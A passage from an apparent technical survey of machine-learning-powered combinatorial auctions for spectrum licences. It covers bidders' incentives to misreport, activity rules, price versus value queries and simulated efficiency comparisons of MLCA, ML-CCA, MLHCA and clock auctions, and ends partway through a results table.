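The example adapts one by Brero and colleagues, in which bidder 2 has reported a value only for AB at the start. Their algorithm would then respond to the lie by asking both bidders about A. Bidder 2 would have made no bid on B alone, and the lie would earn nothing.

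In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved a general result about such failures. Suppose an auctioneer collects full value functions, allocates with an imperfect algorithm, and charges VCG payments. Ties aside, truth-telling can be a dominant strategy only if the algorithm always picks the best allocation from some fixed set. Otherwise, some bidder can gain with a misreport that corrects the algorithm's mistake. The theorem does not directly cover MLCA, which collects answers instead of full value functions, but bidder 1's lie works for the same reason.

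### Push bids

Bidder 1 can get the same result honestly. If it submits its value of 2 for A in a push bid at the start, it can report 1.1 for B and still win A at a price of 1.

This only works for bidders who know which bundles to volunteer. Bidder 1 has three to choose from, but an operator in a sale of 98 licences must choose a few from $2^{98}$ before learning anything about its rivals' demand. Brero and colleagues also suggest letting bidders volunteer facts about their values as a whole, such as "I am only interested in these items". Their simulations did not allow push bids, so they did not test how much push bids help.

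### When truth is an equilibrium

Brero and colleagues prove two results about MLCA's incentives, each under an assumption. The first result assumes that when all other bidders are truthful, $W_{-i}$ does not depend on bidder $i$'s reports. Bidder $i$'s utility is then $W$ minus a constant. Because the others report their true values, $W$ is the true welfare of the final allocation, so bidder $i$ can gain only by making the outcome more efficient. This property is called social welfare alignment.

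The second assumption is that MLCA finds an efficient allocation when everyone is truthful. In that case $W$ equals $V(a^*)$, the highest possible welfare, so no false report can raise it. If the others are truthful, bidder $i$ therefore cannot do better than to be truthful too. This makes truthful bidding an ex-post Nash equilibrium, meaning that a bidder would not regret it even after learning everyone's values. This is weaker than a dominant strategy, which would be optimal even if rivals lied.

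The same argument gives a bound when the assumptions hold only approximately. Let $\ell$ be the welfare that a truthful auction loses, and let $d$ be the most that bidder $i$ could lower $W_{-i}$. A lie can raise $W$ by at most $\ell$, so bidder $i$ gains at most $\ell+d$ by lying.

In MRVM, this bound still allows a large gain from manipulation. MLCA's efficiency there was 96.4%, and its welfare averaged 9,863 in the truthful runs of the manipulation experiments, so $\ell$ is about 370. That is a fifth of a national bidder's average utility of 1,859 and 26 times a regional bidder's 14. A bidder could not expect to gain that much without knowing which allocation is better, but the proof does not rule it out.

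### How plausible the assumptions are

The second assumption amounts to full efficiency. Nisan and Segal's theorem rules out guaranteeing that for general values with only a few hundred questions, so the assumption can only hold for the values that bidders are likely to have. *Prices, Bids, Values* reports that its hybrid auction found the efficient allocation in all 50 simulated auctions in GSVM and SRVM and in 49 of 50 in LSVM. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. In MRVM, the domain closest to a real sale, the assumption clearly fails for MLCA.

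The argument for the first assumption is that the auctioneer ignores bidder $i$'s reports when generating questions for the marginal economy, the one without bidder $i$. Brero and colleagues therefore expect most of the bids that determine $W_{-i}$ to arise independently of those reports. *Prices, Bids, Values* adds that a bidder's surrogate has no direct influence on the questions from marginal economies, which make up most of the questions.

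But only the economy without bidder $i$ excludes bidder $i$'s surrogate. With ten bidders and four questions per round, each rival gets three marginal questions, from economies that the auctioneer draws at random from nine. The economy without bidder $i$ is among them a third of the time, so on average bidder $i$'s surrogate helps choose eleven of every twelve questions that a rival answers. Its influence on most of them may be small, and a bidder would struggle to predict it, but the economies do not isolate rivals' questions from bidder $i$'s surrogate as fully as the argument suggests.

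### Overbidding in simulated auctions

Brero and colleagues tested a strategy aimed at $W_{-i}$. One bidder exaggerates its values for bundles it cannot win, in the hope that the auctioneer will then ask rivals fewer questions that matter for its payment. To keep the lies safe, the researchers gave this bidder information that no real bidder has. It knows $V_R$, the highest true welfare available from the bundles reported so far, and $V_T(b)$, the highest true welfare of any allocation that gives it bundle $b$. If $V_R\le V_T(b)$, it answers truthfully, because $b$ might still win. Otherwise it reports

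$$\hat v_i(b)=v_i(b)+z\,\big(V_R-V_T(b)\big),$$

where $z$ sets how much of the safe margin it uses. In the three-item example of the earlier sections, the best allocation is worth 13 and the best one that gives all three items to bidder 2 is worth 10. Once the reports behind the 13 are in, a bidder 2 with $z=0.5$ would claim that ABC is worth 11.5 instead of 10, and the allocation would not change.

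The results for MRVM are averages of 50 auctions, with standard errors in brackets:

| Strategy | Regional bidder's utility | National bidder's utility | $W_{-i}$ for the national bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 14.14 (3.00) | 1,859 (95) | 8,004 (147) |
| $z=0.25$ | 16.39 (4.49) | 1,883 (96) | 8,003 (147) |
| $z=0.50$ | 16.16 (4.19) | 1,862 (96) | 7,981 (146) |
| $z=0.75$ | 16.48 (4.30) | 1,850 (90) | 7,984 (143) |
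| $z=0.99$ | 14.77 (4.09) | 1,838 (94) | 7,978 (146) |

Local bidders earned almost nothing under any strategy. None of the differences is statistically significant. $W_{-i}$ hardly changed, which supports the first assumption, at least for this strategy. In GSVM the strategy made almost no difference, and in LSVM the most aggressive version cut average utility by about 30%, but this was not significant either.

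The experiment would probably have missed a gain of 5% or even 10% for national bidders, because the standard error of a national bidder's utility is about 5% of the average. Regional bidders earned 4% to 17% more on average at all four levels of overbidding, but these differences are smaller than the noise.

The experiments also tested only one kind of lie. Only one bidder lied at a time, and unlike bidder 1 in the two-item example, it never tried to influence which questions it was asked. The researchers ruled out steering the main economy as impractical, but did not simulate it.

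They left collusion and spite to later work, noting that VCG and the clock auction are also vulnerable to both. Bidder 2's false claim of 11.5 for ABC shows how spite works, because it raises bidder 1's payment from 6 to 7.5 while bidder 2 still pays 1. The experiments measured only the liar's utility, so they do not show how much the overbids cost its rivals.

Collusion can be more damaging. Under VCG payments, two regional operators that each bid 100 million for one province win for free against a national operator's bid of 100 million for the pair. If each valued its province at only 30 million, they would lose by bidding truthfully, but they could both bid 100 million, win and still pay nothing, and efficiency would fall to 60%.

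### Hiding the questions

MLCA makes lying risky by limiting what bidders learn. Bidders never see one another's questions or answers, and each round's questions arrive in shuffled order. In the two-item example, bidder 1 gains from reporting 0.9 because bidder 2 values B at 1. If bidder 2 instead valued B at 0.8 and AB at 1.8, the auctioneer would ask about AB whether or not bidder 1 lied. After the lie, AB would beat B in the final allocation, and bidder 1 would win both items for 1.8, with a utility of 0.2 instead of the 0.3 it would get by telling the truth. Because bidder 1 cannot see bidder 2's reports, it cannot tell whether the lie would help or hurt.

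Shuffling the questions also gives bidders a reason to answer each one carefully, because it hides which questions matter almost only for a rival's payment. A bidder who recognised those questions could answer them carelessly with little effect on their own outcome.

Brero and colleagues acknowledge that hiding information makes the auction less transparent. Bidders would see only a list of bundles, without the prices and demand totals of the clock auction, and could not check that the auctioneer had trained the models as announced. Secrecy may also affect some bidders more than others. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) quote the regional operator Eastlink's objection that anonymous bidding in a later Canadian sale favours large national incumbents, which already have more information.

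### Activity rules and inconsistent answers

The activity rules of clock auctions also limit how bidders can lie. But rules that limit the size of packages, usually by assigning points to each item, sometimes interfere with truthful bidding. They are also designed for prices that only rise, while a machine-learning-powered auction may lower them.

Soumalias and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which requires a bidder's choices to be consistent. Suppose an operator chose Alberta when Alberta and British Columbia each cost 70 million. If Alberta later costs 80 million and British Columbia 100 million, the operator cannot switch to British Columbia, whose price has risen more. The rule works whether prices rise or fall. Ausubel and Baranov found that it improves incentives in the clock auction, and Soumalias and colleagues expect the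 same benefit in theirs.

*Prices, Bids, Values* applies the same idea to value reports, with a cap like the one in the Canadian supplementary round. If a bidder chose bundle $x^r$ at prices $p^r$, its bid $b_i$ on any other bundle $x$ must satisfy

$$b_i(x)\le b_i(x^r)+p^r\cdot(x-x^r).$$

The cap limits how far bidders can inflate bids on bundles they do not expect to win. The version that holds bids to the final round's prices carries over directly, but another common version depends on the points system and needs adapting. MLCA has no prices, so it cannot use these rules.

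The hybrid auction can also detect some lies while training the surrogates. *Prices, Bids, Values* proves that, for both demand and value queries, a monotone network cannot reach zero training error if no monotone value function fits all of a bidder's answers. For example, a bidder who reported 9 for AB and then 8 for ABC would always leave some training error.

The check misses any lie that fits some monotone value function, including bidder 1's report of 0.9 for B and bidder 2's claim of 11.5 for ABC. Errors can also remain after honest answers if the network is too small, the training stops early or the bidder's values are not monotone. The auctioneer can therefore ask the bidder about a persistent error, but cannot treat it as proof of a lie.

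### Auctions with stronger guarantees

Some iterative auctions reach the exact VCG outcome if bidders always choose their best bundle at the current prices. In these auctions, truthful bidding is an ex-post Nash equilibrium, and this requires no assumption about what a model will learn. Brero and Lahaie (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* that truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy because a bidder may gain by lying if a rival's bids fit no value function.

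An auction can compute the payments by running a separate sequence of prices for the main economy and for each marginal economy, then asking each bidder for its value for only the bundle it won. But bidders have no reason to respond carefully to prices that affect only a rival's payment. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* avoids this problem with a single sequence of prices that ends by clearing the main economy and every marginal economy at once. In a simulated loan auction based on Bank of England data, the version with rising prices needed no more rounds than an auction that only found clearing prices, and about a tenth as many demand queries as separate price sequences. The single-sequence auction still needs activity rules to exclude inconsistent bids. For general values, Nisan and Segal's lower bound on communication applies to any such auction.

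*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) keeps a limited guarantee when values are learned. A planner buys services, such as shifts in households' electricity use, and wants to minimise total cost. It asks each participant to compare pairs of options, estimates a cost function from the answers, and uses the estimates to calculate both the allocation and the VCG payments. It chooses all the comparisons in advance, so no participant can influence what the others are asked. The counterpart of MLCA's first assumption therefore holds by design.

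What remains is the error in the participant's own model. Let $c_i$ be participant $i$'s true cost, $\hat c_i$ the estimate from truthful answers, and $S$ the others' total estimated cost. Participant $i$'s utility from allocation $a$ is a constant minus $c_i(a)+S(a)$. If $\hat a$ is the allocation that results from truthful answers, the gain from reaching another allocation $a$ is

$$\big[\hat c_i(\hat a)+S(\hat a)-\hat c_i(a)-S(a)\big]+\big[(c_i(\hat a)-c_i(a))-(\hat c_i(\hat a)-\hat c_i(a))\big].$$

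The first bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ minimises total estimated cost. The second is the error in the estimated cost difference. With high probability this error is at most $\varepsilon_K$, so no lie can gain more than $\varepsilon_K$. This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

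This guarantee requires costs to be linear in $d$ known features and more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per participant. In a spectrum sale with one feature for each of 98 licences, that is more than 4,851 comparisons per participant, even without features for complements. A truthful participant can also lose up to $\varepsilon_K$ because the payments are based on estimates, whereas MLCA never charges a bidder more than the value it reported.

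### What strategic bidders do to a clock auction

Simulations that assume truthful bidding can mislead an auctioneer choosing between rules, as d'Eon and colleagues showed for a small clock auction. Two simulated operators each want to give up two impaired licences to buy one better licence. If both try at once, demand for the impaired licences would fall below supply, so the auctioneer cannot accept every request. Under one rule, the auctioneer processes all of one operator's requests first, so that operator can switch. Under the other, the auctioneer processes single licences in random order, so usually each operator drops only one licence and neither has enough bidding rights to buy the better one.

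The researchers trained bidding strategies by reinforcement learning, with values drawn from MRVM. Of 1,000 training runs, 904 ended in an exact equilibrium, in which neither operator could gain by changing its strategy alone. Under the second rule, the operators learned not to switch at the same time. When each operator had three or more possible sets of values, this sometimes led to longer auctions with higher revenue and lower welfare than under the first rule.

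When operators simply asked for their most profitable bundle in every round, the revenue result reversed. The auctions were equally long under both rules, but the first rule raised more money because the second often left a licence unsold. This straightforward bidding was not an equilibrium in the games with seven possible sets of values per operator. The pattern also changed in games with three operators, where the first rule led to longer auctions and higher revenue. The results are therefore stronger evidence that assuming truthful bidders is dangerous than that either rule is better.

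*Prices, Bids, Values* suggests applying such methods to learned auctions in future work. Paul Tosta and colleagues trained each pricing policy on about 200,000 simulated rounds, even for a sale of one item, and still assume that every bidder answers each price truthfully.

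## Should the auction ask about prices or about values?

MLCA and most of its successors rely on value queries, while the clock auctions that governments run rely on demand queries. Soumalias and colleagues give several reasons why practitioners prefer demand queries. A bidder can choose between alternatives without stating a value for any of them, and can concentrate on how prices relate to total demand. It cannot use its choice of bid amounts to signal to rivals or collude tacitly. If the auctioneer finds clearing prices, they prove that the outcome is efficient, so the auction can stop early.

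The drawback is that the answer contains no value. Suppose the operator that values British Columbia at 80 million, Alberta at 60 and the pair at 200 sees a price of 70 for each province and asks for both. Writing $x^*$ for its choice at prices $p$, the auctioneer learns that

$$v(x^*)-p\cdot x^*\ \ge\ v(x)-p\cdot x \quad\text{for every bundle } x.$$

The pair is therefore worth at least 140, and at least 70 more than either British Columbia or Alberta alone. In a sale of 98 licences, one answer gives such a comparison between the chosen bundle and every other bundle, but none of these comparisons shows that the pair is worth 200. The auctioneer counts the answer as a bid of 140 when allocating the items.

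### Prices from beliefs

The first learned auctions of this kind represented bidders' values with probability distributions instead of neural networks. *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* deals with single-minded bidders, each of whom wants only one particular bundle. The auctioneer starts with a normal distribution for each bidder's value and updates it after every answer. Suppose it estimates that a licence is worth about 100 million to an operator, with a standard deviation of 30 million. If the operator asks for the licence at a price of 110 million, the estimate rises to about 131 million and the standard deviation falls to 16 million. If the operator declines, the estimate falls to 82 million and the standard deviation to 20 million. The published rule allows for occasional bidding errors, so its revisions are slightly smaller.

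Brero, Lahaie and Seuken (2018), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning*, extended the method to bidders with any value function. Their price rule uses $L(p)$, the sum of the bidders' best attainable utilities and the seller's revenue. Let $G(p)$ be the amount by which $L(p)$ exceeds the highest possible welfare, so that $G(p)=0$ at clearing prices. The auctioneer looks for the prices with the highest score

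$$\Psi(p)=\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda G(p)}\big],$$

where the average runs over the values it still considers possible and $\lambda$ sets how fast the score drops as prices move away from clearing. It finds them by alternating between two steps: it draws sample values that fit the current candidate prices, then solves a linear program for the prices that come closest to clearing the market for those samples.

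This saves many rounds. In one test with single-minded bidders, the Bayesian rule took 4.5 rounds on average, while prices that followed excess demand took 21.3 on the same auctions, even using the fastest of 100 step sizes for each auction.

But the rule discards most of the information in each answer. When the operator chooses both provinces at 70 each, the rule records only that the pair is worth at least 140 and ignores that the operator preferred the pair to either province alone at those prices. Soumalias and colleagues add that the beliefs treat overlapping bundles as unrelated, so an answer about one doesn't change the beliefs about the other, and that the linear programs become too large even in medium-sized sales.

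### Learning from the whole choice

The machine learning-powered combinatorial clock auction (ML-CCA) of Soumalias and colleagues keeps the bidders' side of the clock auction and replaces the rule that sets the prices. It trains a monotone network $\tilde v$ for each bidder on that bidder's choices. For every past price list, a solver finds the bundle $\hat x$ that the bidder would choose if the network were right. If the bidder actually chose $x^*$, the training penalty is the difference in predicted utility:

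$$\big[\tilde v(\hat x)-p\cdot\hat x\big]-\big[\tilde v(x^*)-p\cdot x^*\big].$$

Suppose the network predicts values of 80 for British Columbia, 60 for Alberta and 140 for the pair. At prices of 70 each, it predicts that the operator will take British Columbia for a profit of 10, because the pair would bring a profit of zero. If the operator takes the pair instead, the penalty is the difference, 10, and training raises the predicted value of the pair or lowers that of British Columbia. The penalty reaches zero once the pair's predicted value is at least 70 above British Columbia's, for example at 150 and 80. A total penalty of zero means that the network satisfies every inequality in every answer, so no information is lost. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to learn what participants in local electricity trading want.

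In the example, training can stop with the network valuing a pair at 150 when it is worth 200, and only further questions at higher prices would correct this. If every non-empty bundle were worth 50 million more, the operator would make the same choices until prices rose far enough for it to drop out. In a test on a national bidder from MRVM, the trained network predicted the values of the bundles the bidder had chosen almost perfectly, except that all its predictions were off by about the same amount. This hardly matters for setting prices, because a constant error shifts $L(p)$ by the same amount at all prices where the bidder buys something.

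The auctioneer then looks for the prices that minimise $L(p)$, with the networks in place of the true values. A short argument shows why this is the right target. If there are $c_j$ copies of item $j$, then for any feasible allocation $a$,

$$\sum_i v_i(a_i)=\sum_i\big(v_i(a_i)-p\cdot a_i\big)+\sum_i p\cdot a_i\ \le\ \sum_i\max_x\big(v_i(x)-p\cdot x\big)+\sum_j c_jp_j=L(p).$$

At prices $p$, no bidder can get more utility than its best bundle gives, and the seller cannot earn more than the total price of all the items. $L(p)$ is the sum of these maxima, so no allocation's welfare can exceed it. At clearing prices, one allocation reaches every maximum, so its welfare equals $L(p)$ and is the highest possible.

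Finding the minimum is easier than it looks, because $L$ is convex and its slope has a simple meaning. When the price of item $j$ rises by one, the seller's revenue rises by $c_j$, and the bidders' utilities fall by the number of copies they want. The auctioneer therefore repeats the step

$$p_j\leftarrow p_j+\gamma\Big(\sum_i\hat x_{ij}(p)-c_j\Big),$$

where $\hat x_{ij}(p)$ is the number of copies that bidder $i$'s network would request and $\gamma$ is the step size. At 70 for each province, the operator above wants both and its rival wants Alberta, so only Alberta's price goes up. This looks like an ordinary clock auction, but the auctioneer runs hundreds of imaginary rounds on the networks before it bothers the bidders with one real price list. The real prices can also fall from one round to the next.

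Soumalias and colleagues made one change to the step so that prices rise faster when demand exceeds supply than they fall when demand is too low. The auctioneer keeps increasing this difference in speed until the networks predict no excess demand for any item. When no clearing prices exist, the final allocation has to combine bids from different answers, and bids that together ask for more than the supply cannot all be accepted.

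With up to 100 price lists per auction, ML-CCA cleared the market in 56% of simulated sales in GSVM, 26% in LSVM, 13% in SRVM and none in MRVM. The ordinary clock auction cleared it in 3%, 0%, 8% and 0%. Soumalias and colleagues write that no item prices ever clear MRVM, but *Prices, Bids, Values*, which has mostly the same authors, treats this as an open question.

No single-item prices clear the market for the two provinces, but two price lists are enough to find the efficient allocation. With British Columbia at 75 and Alberta at 125, the first operator asks for British Columbia alone. With British Columbia at 120 and Alberta still at 125, the second asks for Alberta alone. The auctioneer can combine these answers from different rounds to get the efficient allocation.

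### Looking more than one question ahead

The Bayesian rule and ML-CCA both post the prices that look best for clearing the market in the current round. That greedy choice led to extra rounds in the one-item sale with three possible pairs of values, and Paul Tosta and colleagues proved that the number of extra rounds has no upper limit. Their proof uses the same kind of sale with $K$ possible pairs. Pair $k$ consists of the values $k/K$ and $(2k-1)/(2K)$, and its probability is proportional to $k$. Any price between the two values clears the market.

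The greedy auctioneer tries the highest pair first because it is the most likely, but each failure rules out only one pair. An auctioneer who tries the middle pair halves the list each time, because the true pair is lower if no bidders are interested and higher if two are. With $K$ pairs, the greedy plan takes $(K+2)/3$ rounds on average, and the halving plan takes at most $\log_2(K+1)$, rounded up. For 100 pairs, that is 34 rounds on average against at most 7.

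FastCombo is a neural network designed to find such plans automatically. It is trained by reinforcement learning on complete simulated auctions, so a price earns credit for the rounds it saves later. In the sale with three pairs, FastCombo needs 1.65 rounds and the Bayesian rule needs 1.85 at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.1$, however, the Bayesian rule opens at a price of 4 instead of 5 and also needs 1.65.

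In larger sales the advantage mostly disappears. These are the results for ten bidders and twelve items in four domains of the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, an older generator of test cases. The round counts cover only auctions that all the compared methods cleared:

| Domain | Cleared, FastCombo | Cleared, Bayesian | Rounds, FastCombo | Rounds, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.74% | 71.28% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
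| Paths | 95.10% | 95.46% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.23% | 95.54% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.59% | 98.36% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

FastCombo's clear advantage is computing time. It takes 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction to choose prices, and the Bayesian rule takes roughly 300 to 900 times as long. FastCombo's time excludes training, which took eight million simulated rounds per domain. But the Bayesian rule still needs less than a minute for a whole auction, so in a spectrum sale with five rounds a day, saving one round matters more than saving all of this computing time.

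FastCombo also assumes much more than ML-CCA. Every bidder is single-minded, meaning it wants only one bundle, and the auctioneer knows from the start which bundle that is, so only its value is private. Operators who would accept any of many sets of licences don't fit this model, and Paul Tosta and colleagues leave spectrum values to later work.

### What price questions cannot find

*Prices, Bids, Values* proves that on some instances no set of demand queries, even an infinite one, achieves more than slightly above 50% efficiency. Its example is a sale of ten identical blocks with one price per block. Bidder 1 needs a single block and values it at 100. Bidder 2 values $x$ blocks at $9x+x^2/25$, so nine are worth 84.24 and all ten are worth 94.

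The best allocation gives one block to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a welfare of 184.24. But each extra block is worth slightly more to bidder 2 than the one before, so bidder 2 asks for all ten when the price per block is below 9.4 and none when it is above, and never asks for nine. The auctioneer can sell either one block to bidder 1 or all ten to bidder 2, so welfare is at most 100, an efficiency of 54%. It doesn't help if the bidders also report their true values for every bundle they asked for, because those bundles don't include nine blocks for bidder 2.

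The paper presents the theorem as a general limit on demand queries, but the proof needs identical items that share a price. By contrast, an old result by Blumrosen and Nisan shows that if every item has its own price, demand queries can recover the exact value of any bundle. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restates the method. To find out what item $j$ adds to a bundle, the auctioneer prices everything outside the bundle too high to buy, offers the rest of the bundle free and varies the price of $j$. The bidder takes $j$ as long as its price is below what it adds. Repeating this item by item and adding up the results gives the value of the whole bundle.

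Separate prices also make the sale of ten blocks efficient. Suppose the auction prices nine blocks at 9.3 each and the tenth at 10. Bidder 2 would gain 0.54 from the nine cheaper blocks, 0.30 from all ten and less from any other choice, so it asks for the nine. In another round, the auction prices the tenth block at 90 and the others at 95 each, and bidder 1 asks for the tenth. The two requests don't overlap, so the auction can grant both.

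More generally, an auctioneer with a price for every item can steer a bidder to any bundle, or to a part of it that the bidder values just as much, by pricing everything else prohibitively high. If bidders then report their values for the bundles they chose, enough demand queries lead to full efficiency. The 50% limit therefore applies to auctions that group identical licences under one price, as Canada's did and ML-CCA does. With $c$ copies of a licence, the same construction lowers efficiency to about $c/(2c-1)$, which is 67% for two copies and 52% for fourteen.

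*Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) summarises the classical result that a moderate number of demand queries can replace a value query, but for many kinds of value function, a moderate number of value queries cannot replace a demand query under standard assumptions about computation. This is little help in practice, because a moderate number of queries is still a lot for a bidder. For a bundle of 20 licences, finding what each licence adds, to the nearest of 1,000 price steps, takes 10 demand queries per licence, or 200 queries to replace one value query.

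A second weakness, which can arise even without identical items, is that an additional answer can make the outcome worse, because the auctioneer counts a chosen bundle at its price. Suppose bidder 1 values item 1 at 400, item 2 at 2 and both together at 400, while bidder 2 values item 1 at 1.1 and has no use for item 2.

| Prices for items 1 and 2 | Bidder 1 asks for | Bidder 2 asks for | Best combination of bids |
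|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | item 1 | item 1 | item 1 to either bidder, 1 |
| 1.2 and 1 | item 1 | nothing | item 1 to bidder 1, 1.2 |
| 401 and 1 | item 2 | nothing | item 2 to bidder 1, item 1 to bidder 2, 2 |

After the second question, the outcome is efficient. The third elicits a bid of 1 for item 2, which together with bidder 2's old bid of 1 for item 1 beats 1.2. Efficiency drops from 100% to under 1% because the auctioneer does not know that bidder 1 would pay 400 for item 1. The supplementary round of a clock auction can repair this if bidders raise their earlier bids to their true values. In simulations without that repair, the clock auction's average efficiency in LSVM was higher after 5 rounds than after 100.

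### Prices first, then values

The machine learning-powered hybrid combinatorial auction (MLHCA) in *Prices, Bids, Values* uses both kinds of question. In the experiments, each bidder answers 100 questions. The first 20 are demand queries that follow the clock auction's price rule with larger steps, and the next 20 are demand queries chosen as in ML-CCA. If none of the price lists clears the market, the remaining 60 are value queries. Every four rounds, the auctioneer retrains the networks and uses them to compute one allocation for the main economy and three for marginal economies, then asks about one of these allocations in each round.

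Demand queries come first because they quickly reveal which bundles matter. The paper's proof uses one bidder who places an enormous value on the complete set of items and no value on anything less, and a rival who values every bundle at almost nothing. With $2^{98}$ possible bundles, 500 random value queries will almost certainly miss the complete set, but the first bidder will ask for it in response to a demand query at any reasonable prices.

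This is a weak argument against existing auctions, since an auctioneer can ask every bidder about the complete set at the start, as BOCA already does. But the argument holds if one bidder wants a particular half of the items and another wants the other half, each at the same high value. Asking about the complete set then leads to 50% efficiency, and random bundles almost never contain the half a bidder wants. If the auctioneer instead quotes one list of low prices, each bidder asks for exactly its own half, and the sale is efficient.

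Value queries come last because they let the auctioneer ask about bundles that a bidder would not request at any prices. In the sale of ten blocks, suppose the auctioneer has tried prices just below and just above 9.4. Bidder 2's network then predicts a value of about 9.4 per block, since a straight line is the simplest function that fits the answers. The networks' predicted best allocation gives one block to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, with a predicted value of 84.6 for the nine. The auctioneer asks bidder 2 for its value for nine blocks, bidder 2 answers 84.24, and efficiency rises from 54% to 100%.

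Switching between the two phases is risky because first-phase bids are prices, while second-phase bids are true values. In the example with values of 400 and 1.1, suppose the auctioneer moves to value queries after the second price list and asks bidder 1 about item 2 and bidder 2 about item 1. Their answers, 2 and 1.1, together beat the old bid of 1.2 for item 1, so the sale loses more than 99% of its welfare.

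MLHCA prevents this with a *bridge bid*, in which the auctioneer's first value query to each bidder is for the bundle that bidder would win if the auction ended at that moment. Bidder 1 reports 400 for item 1, and nothing can displace it. If bidders are truthful, this protection holds in general, because after the bridge bid the auctioneer counts the provisional allocation at its true welfare and every other allocation at no more than its true welfare. A different allocation can therefore win only if it is at least as good.

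The designers tested the bridge bid in 50 simulated MRVM auctions. Without it, efficiency fell by 7.3 percentage points at the first value query, and the auction needed 20 value queries to recover. The same weak competition that keeps the hybrid auction's revenue low in MRVM causes this drop. In the other domains, the prices bidders accept are closer to their values, and the bridge bid matters less. By the end of the MRVM auctions, efficiency was about the same with and without the bridge bid, so it mainly protects efficiency if the auction stops early.

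### Training on both kinds of answer

The hybrid's networks learn from both phases. Each pass through the data trains them first on the bidder's choices, with the utility penalty, and then on the reported values, with an ordinary regression penalty. To test whether the mixture helps, the designers trained networks for national bidders in MRVM on 60 answers of three kinds. They tested the networks on two sets of bundles, one random and one containing the bundles the bidder would choose at random prices. The table shows $R^2$, averaged over ten bidders. The last column ignores any error that is the same for all bundles.

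| Training answers | Random bundles | Chosen bundles | Chosen bundles, constant error ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 demand, 20 value | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 60 value | 0.73 | −10.07 | 0.20 |
| 60 demand | 0.24 | −3.07 | 0.76 |

The random value queries did not include the kind of bundle that a bidder wants, and the network trained on them predicted values that were far too low for those bundles. The network trained on demand queries ranked those bundles well but got their absolute values wrong. Twenty reported values were enough to correct most of that error.

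The mixture's advantage is specific to MRVM. In GSVM and SRVM, 60 value queries did as well as the mixture or better on both sets. In LSVM, value queries were best for random bundles, at 0.67 against 0.38 for the mixture, and demand queries were best for chosen bundles, at 0.99 against 0.88. The value queries in this experiment were also random, whereas in an auction the networks select the bundles to ask about.

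A further test reversed the phases, putting 80 value queries before 20 demand queries. In LSVM, the reversed auction lost 5.12% of the best welfare, while MLHCA lost 0.04%, and the demand queries at the end added nothing. The designers take this as strong evidence for starting with prices. But BOCA, which uses only value queries, lost just 0.39% in the same domain, so the order alone cannot explain the 5.12% loss. Part of the loss may come from the reversed auction's network settings, which the designers had tuned on a mixture of 40 demand and 30 value queries. In SRVM, the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the paper has no results for the reversed order in MRVM.

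## How much efficiency do these auctions gain in tests?

In MRVM, the simulated domain closest to a real spectrum sale, the best learned auctions lose 3.6% to 4.8% of the possible welfare, and the combinatorial clock auction loses 5.8% to 7.5%. The figures vary because researchers asked bidders different numbers of questions and made different assumptions about how bidders behave in a clock auction. In the smaller domains, the clock auction sometimes matches or slightly outperforms the learned ones.

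### MLCA with up to 500 questions

In 2021, Brero and colleagues compared MLCA with the clock auction on 100 simulated sales in each of GSVM and LSVM, and 50 in MRVM. MLCA asked each bidder at most 100 value queries in GSVM and 500 in LSVM and MRVM. The clock auction started from reserve prices of 1% of the average licence value and raised prices by 5% a round, the increment the Canadian auction used in most of its rounds.

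The rules of a clock auction do not determine which extra bundles bidders will name in the supplementary round. No theory says what they should do either, so Brero and colleagues consulted industry experts and tried three kinds of behaviour:

- Clock bids: bidders add nothing, and each bundle they requested counts at the highest price at which they requested it.
- Raised clock bids: bidders report their true value for every bundle they requested.
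- Profit max: bidders also report their true values for the bundles that are most profitable at the final clock prices, 100 of them in GSVM and 500 in LSVM and MRVM.

The table shows average efficiency:

| Auction | GSVM | LSVM | MRVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCA, quadratic kernel | 100.0% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| MLCA, linear kernel | 99.7% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| Clock auction, profit max | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
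| Clock auction, raised clock bids | 94.0% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Clock auction, clock bids | 88.8% | 82.4% | 93.2% |
| Random allocation | 19.6% | 20.4% | 34.4% |

In MRVM, MLCA's efficiency was 2.2 percentage points higher than that of the best version of the clock auction, which reduced the lost welfare by more than a third. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on the surrogate. With linear surrogates, MLCA did slightly worse than the clock auction with profit-max bidding.

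In LSVM the clock auction was 0.3 points more efficient, which is also a statistically significant difference. Brero and colleagues point out that LSVM's regional bidders care about relatively few bundles, so 500 well-chosen reports describe almost everything they want. In MRVM, 500 reports cover only a tiny part of what bidders want, so a model that generalises from them helps more.

The profit-max benchmark is generous to the clock auction. An operator would have to find its 500 most profitable bundles among $2^{98}$ and report up to 640 values, in addition to answering price questions in about 140 clock rounds. MLCA's bidders reported 500 values and answered no price questions. The simulated clock auction also let bidders ask for a number of interchangeable licences, while MLCA treated every licence as different.

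### Newer designs with 100 questions

*Prices, Bids, Values* tested the hybrid auction MLHCA in 2025 with a much smaller budget of 100 questions per bidder. MLHCA splits them between demand and value queries, ML-CCA and the ordinary clock auction use only demand queries, and the other designs use only value queries. The table shows the average percentage of the best possible welfare that each design lost. The results for the clock auctions are based only on clock bids.

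| Design | Year | GSVM | LSVM | SRVM | MRVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLHCA | 2025 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 4.81 |
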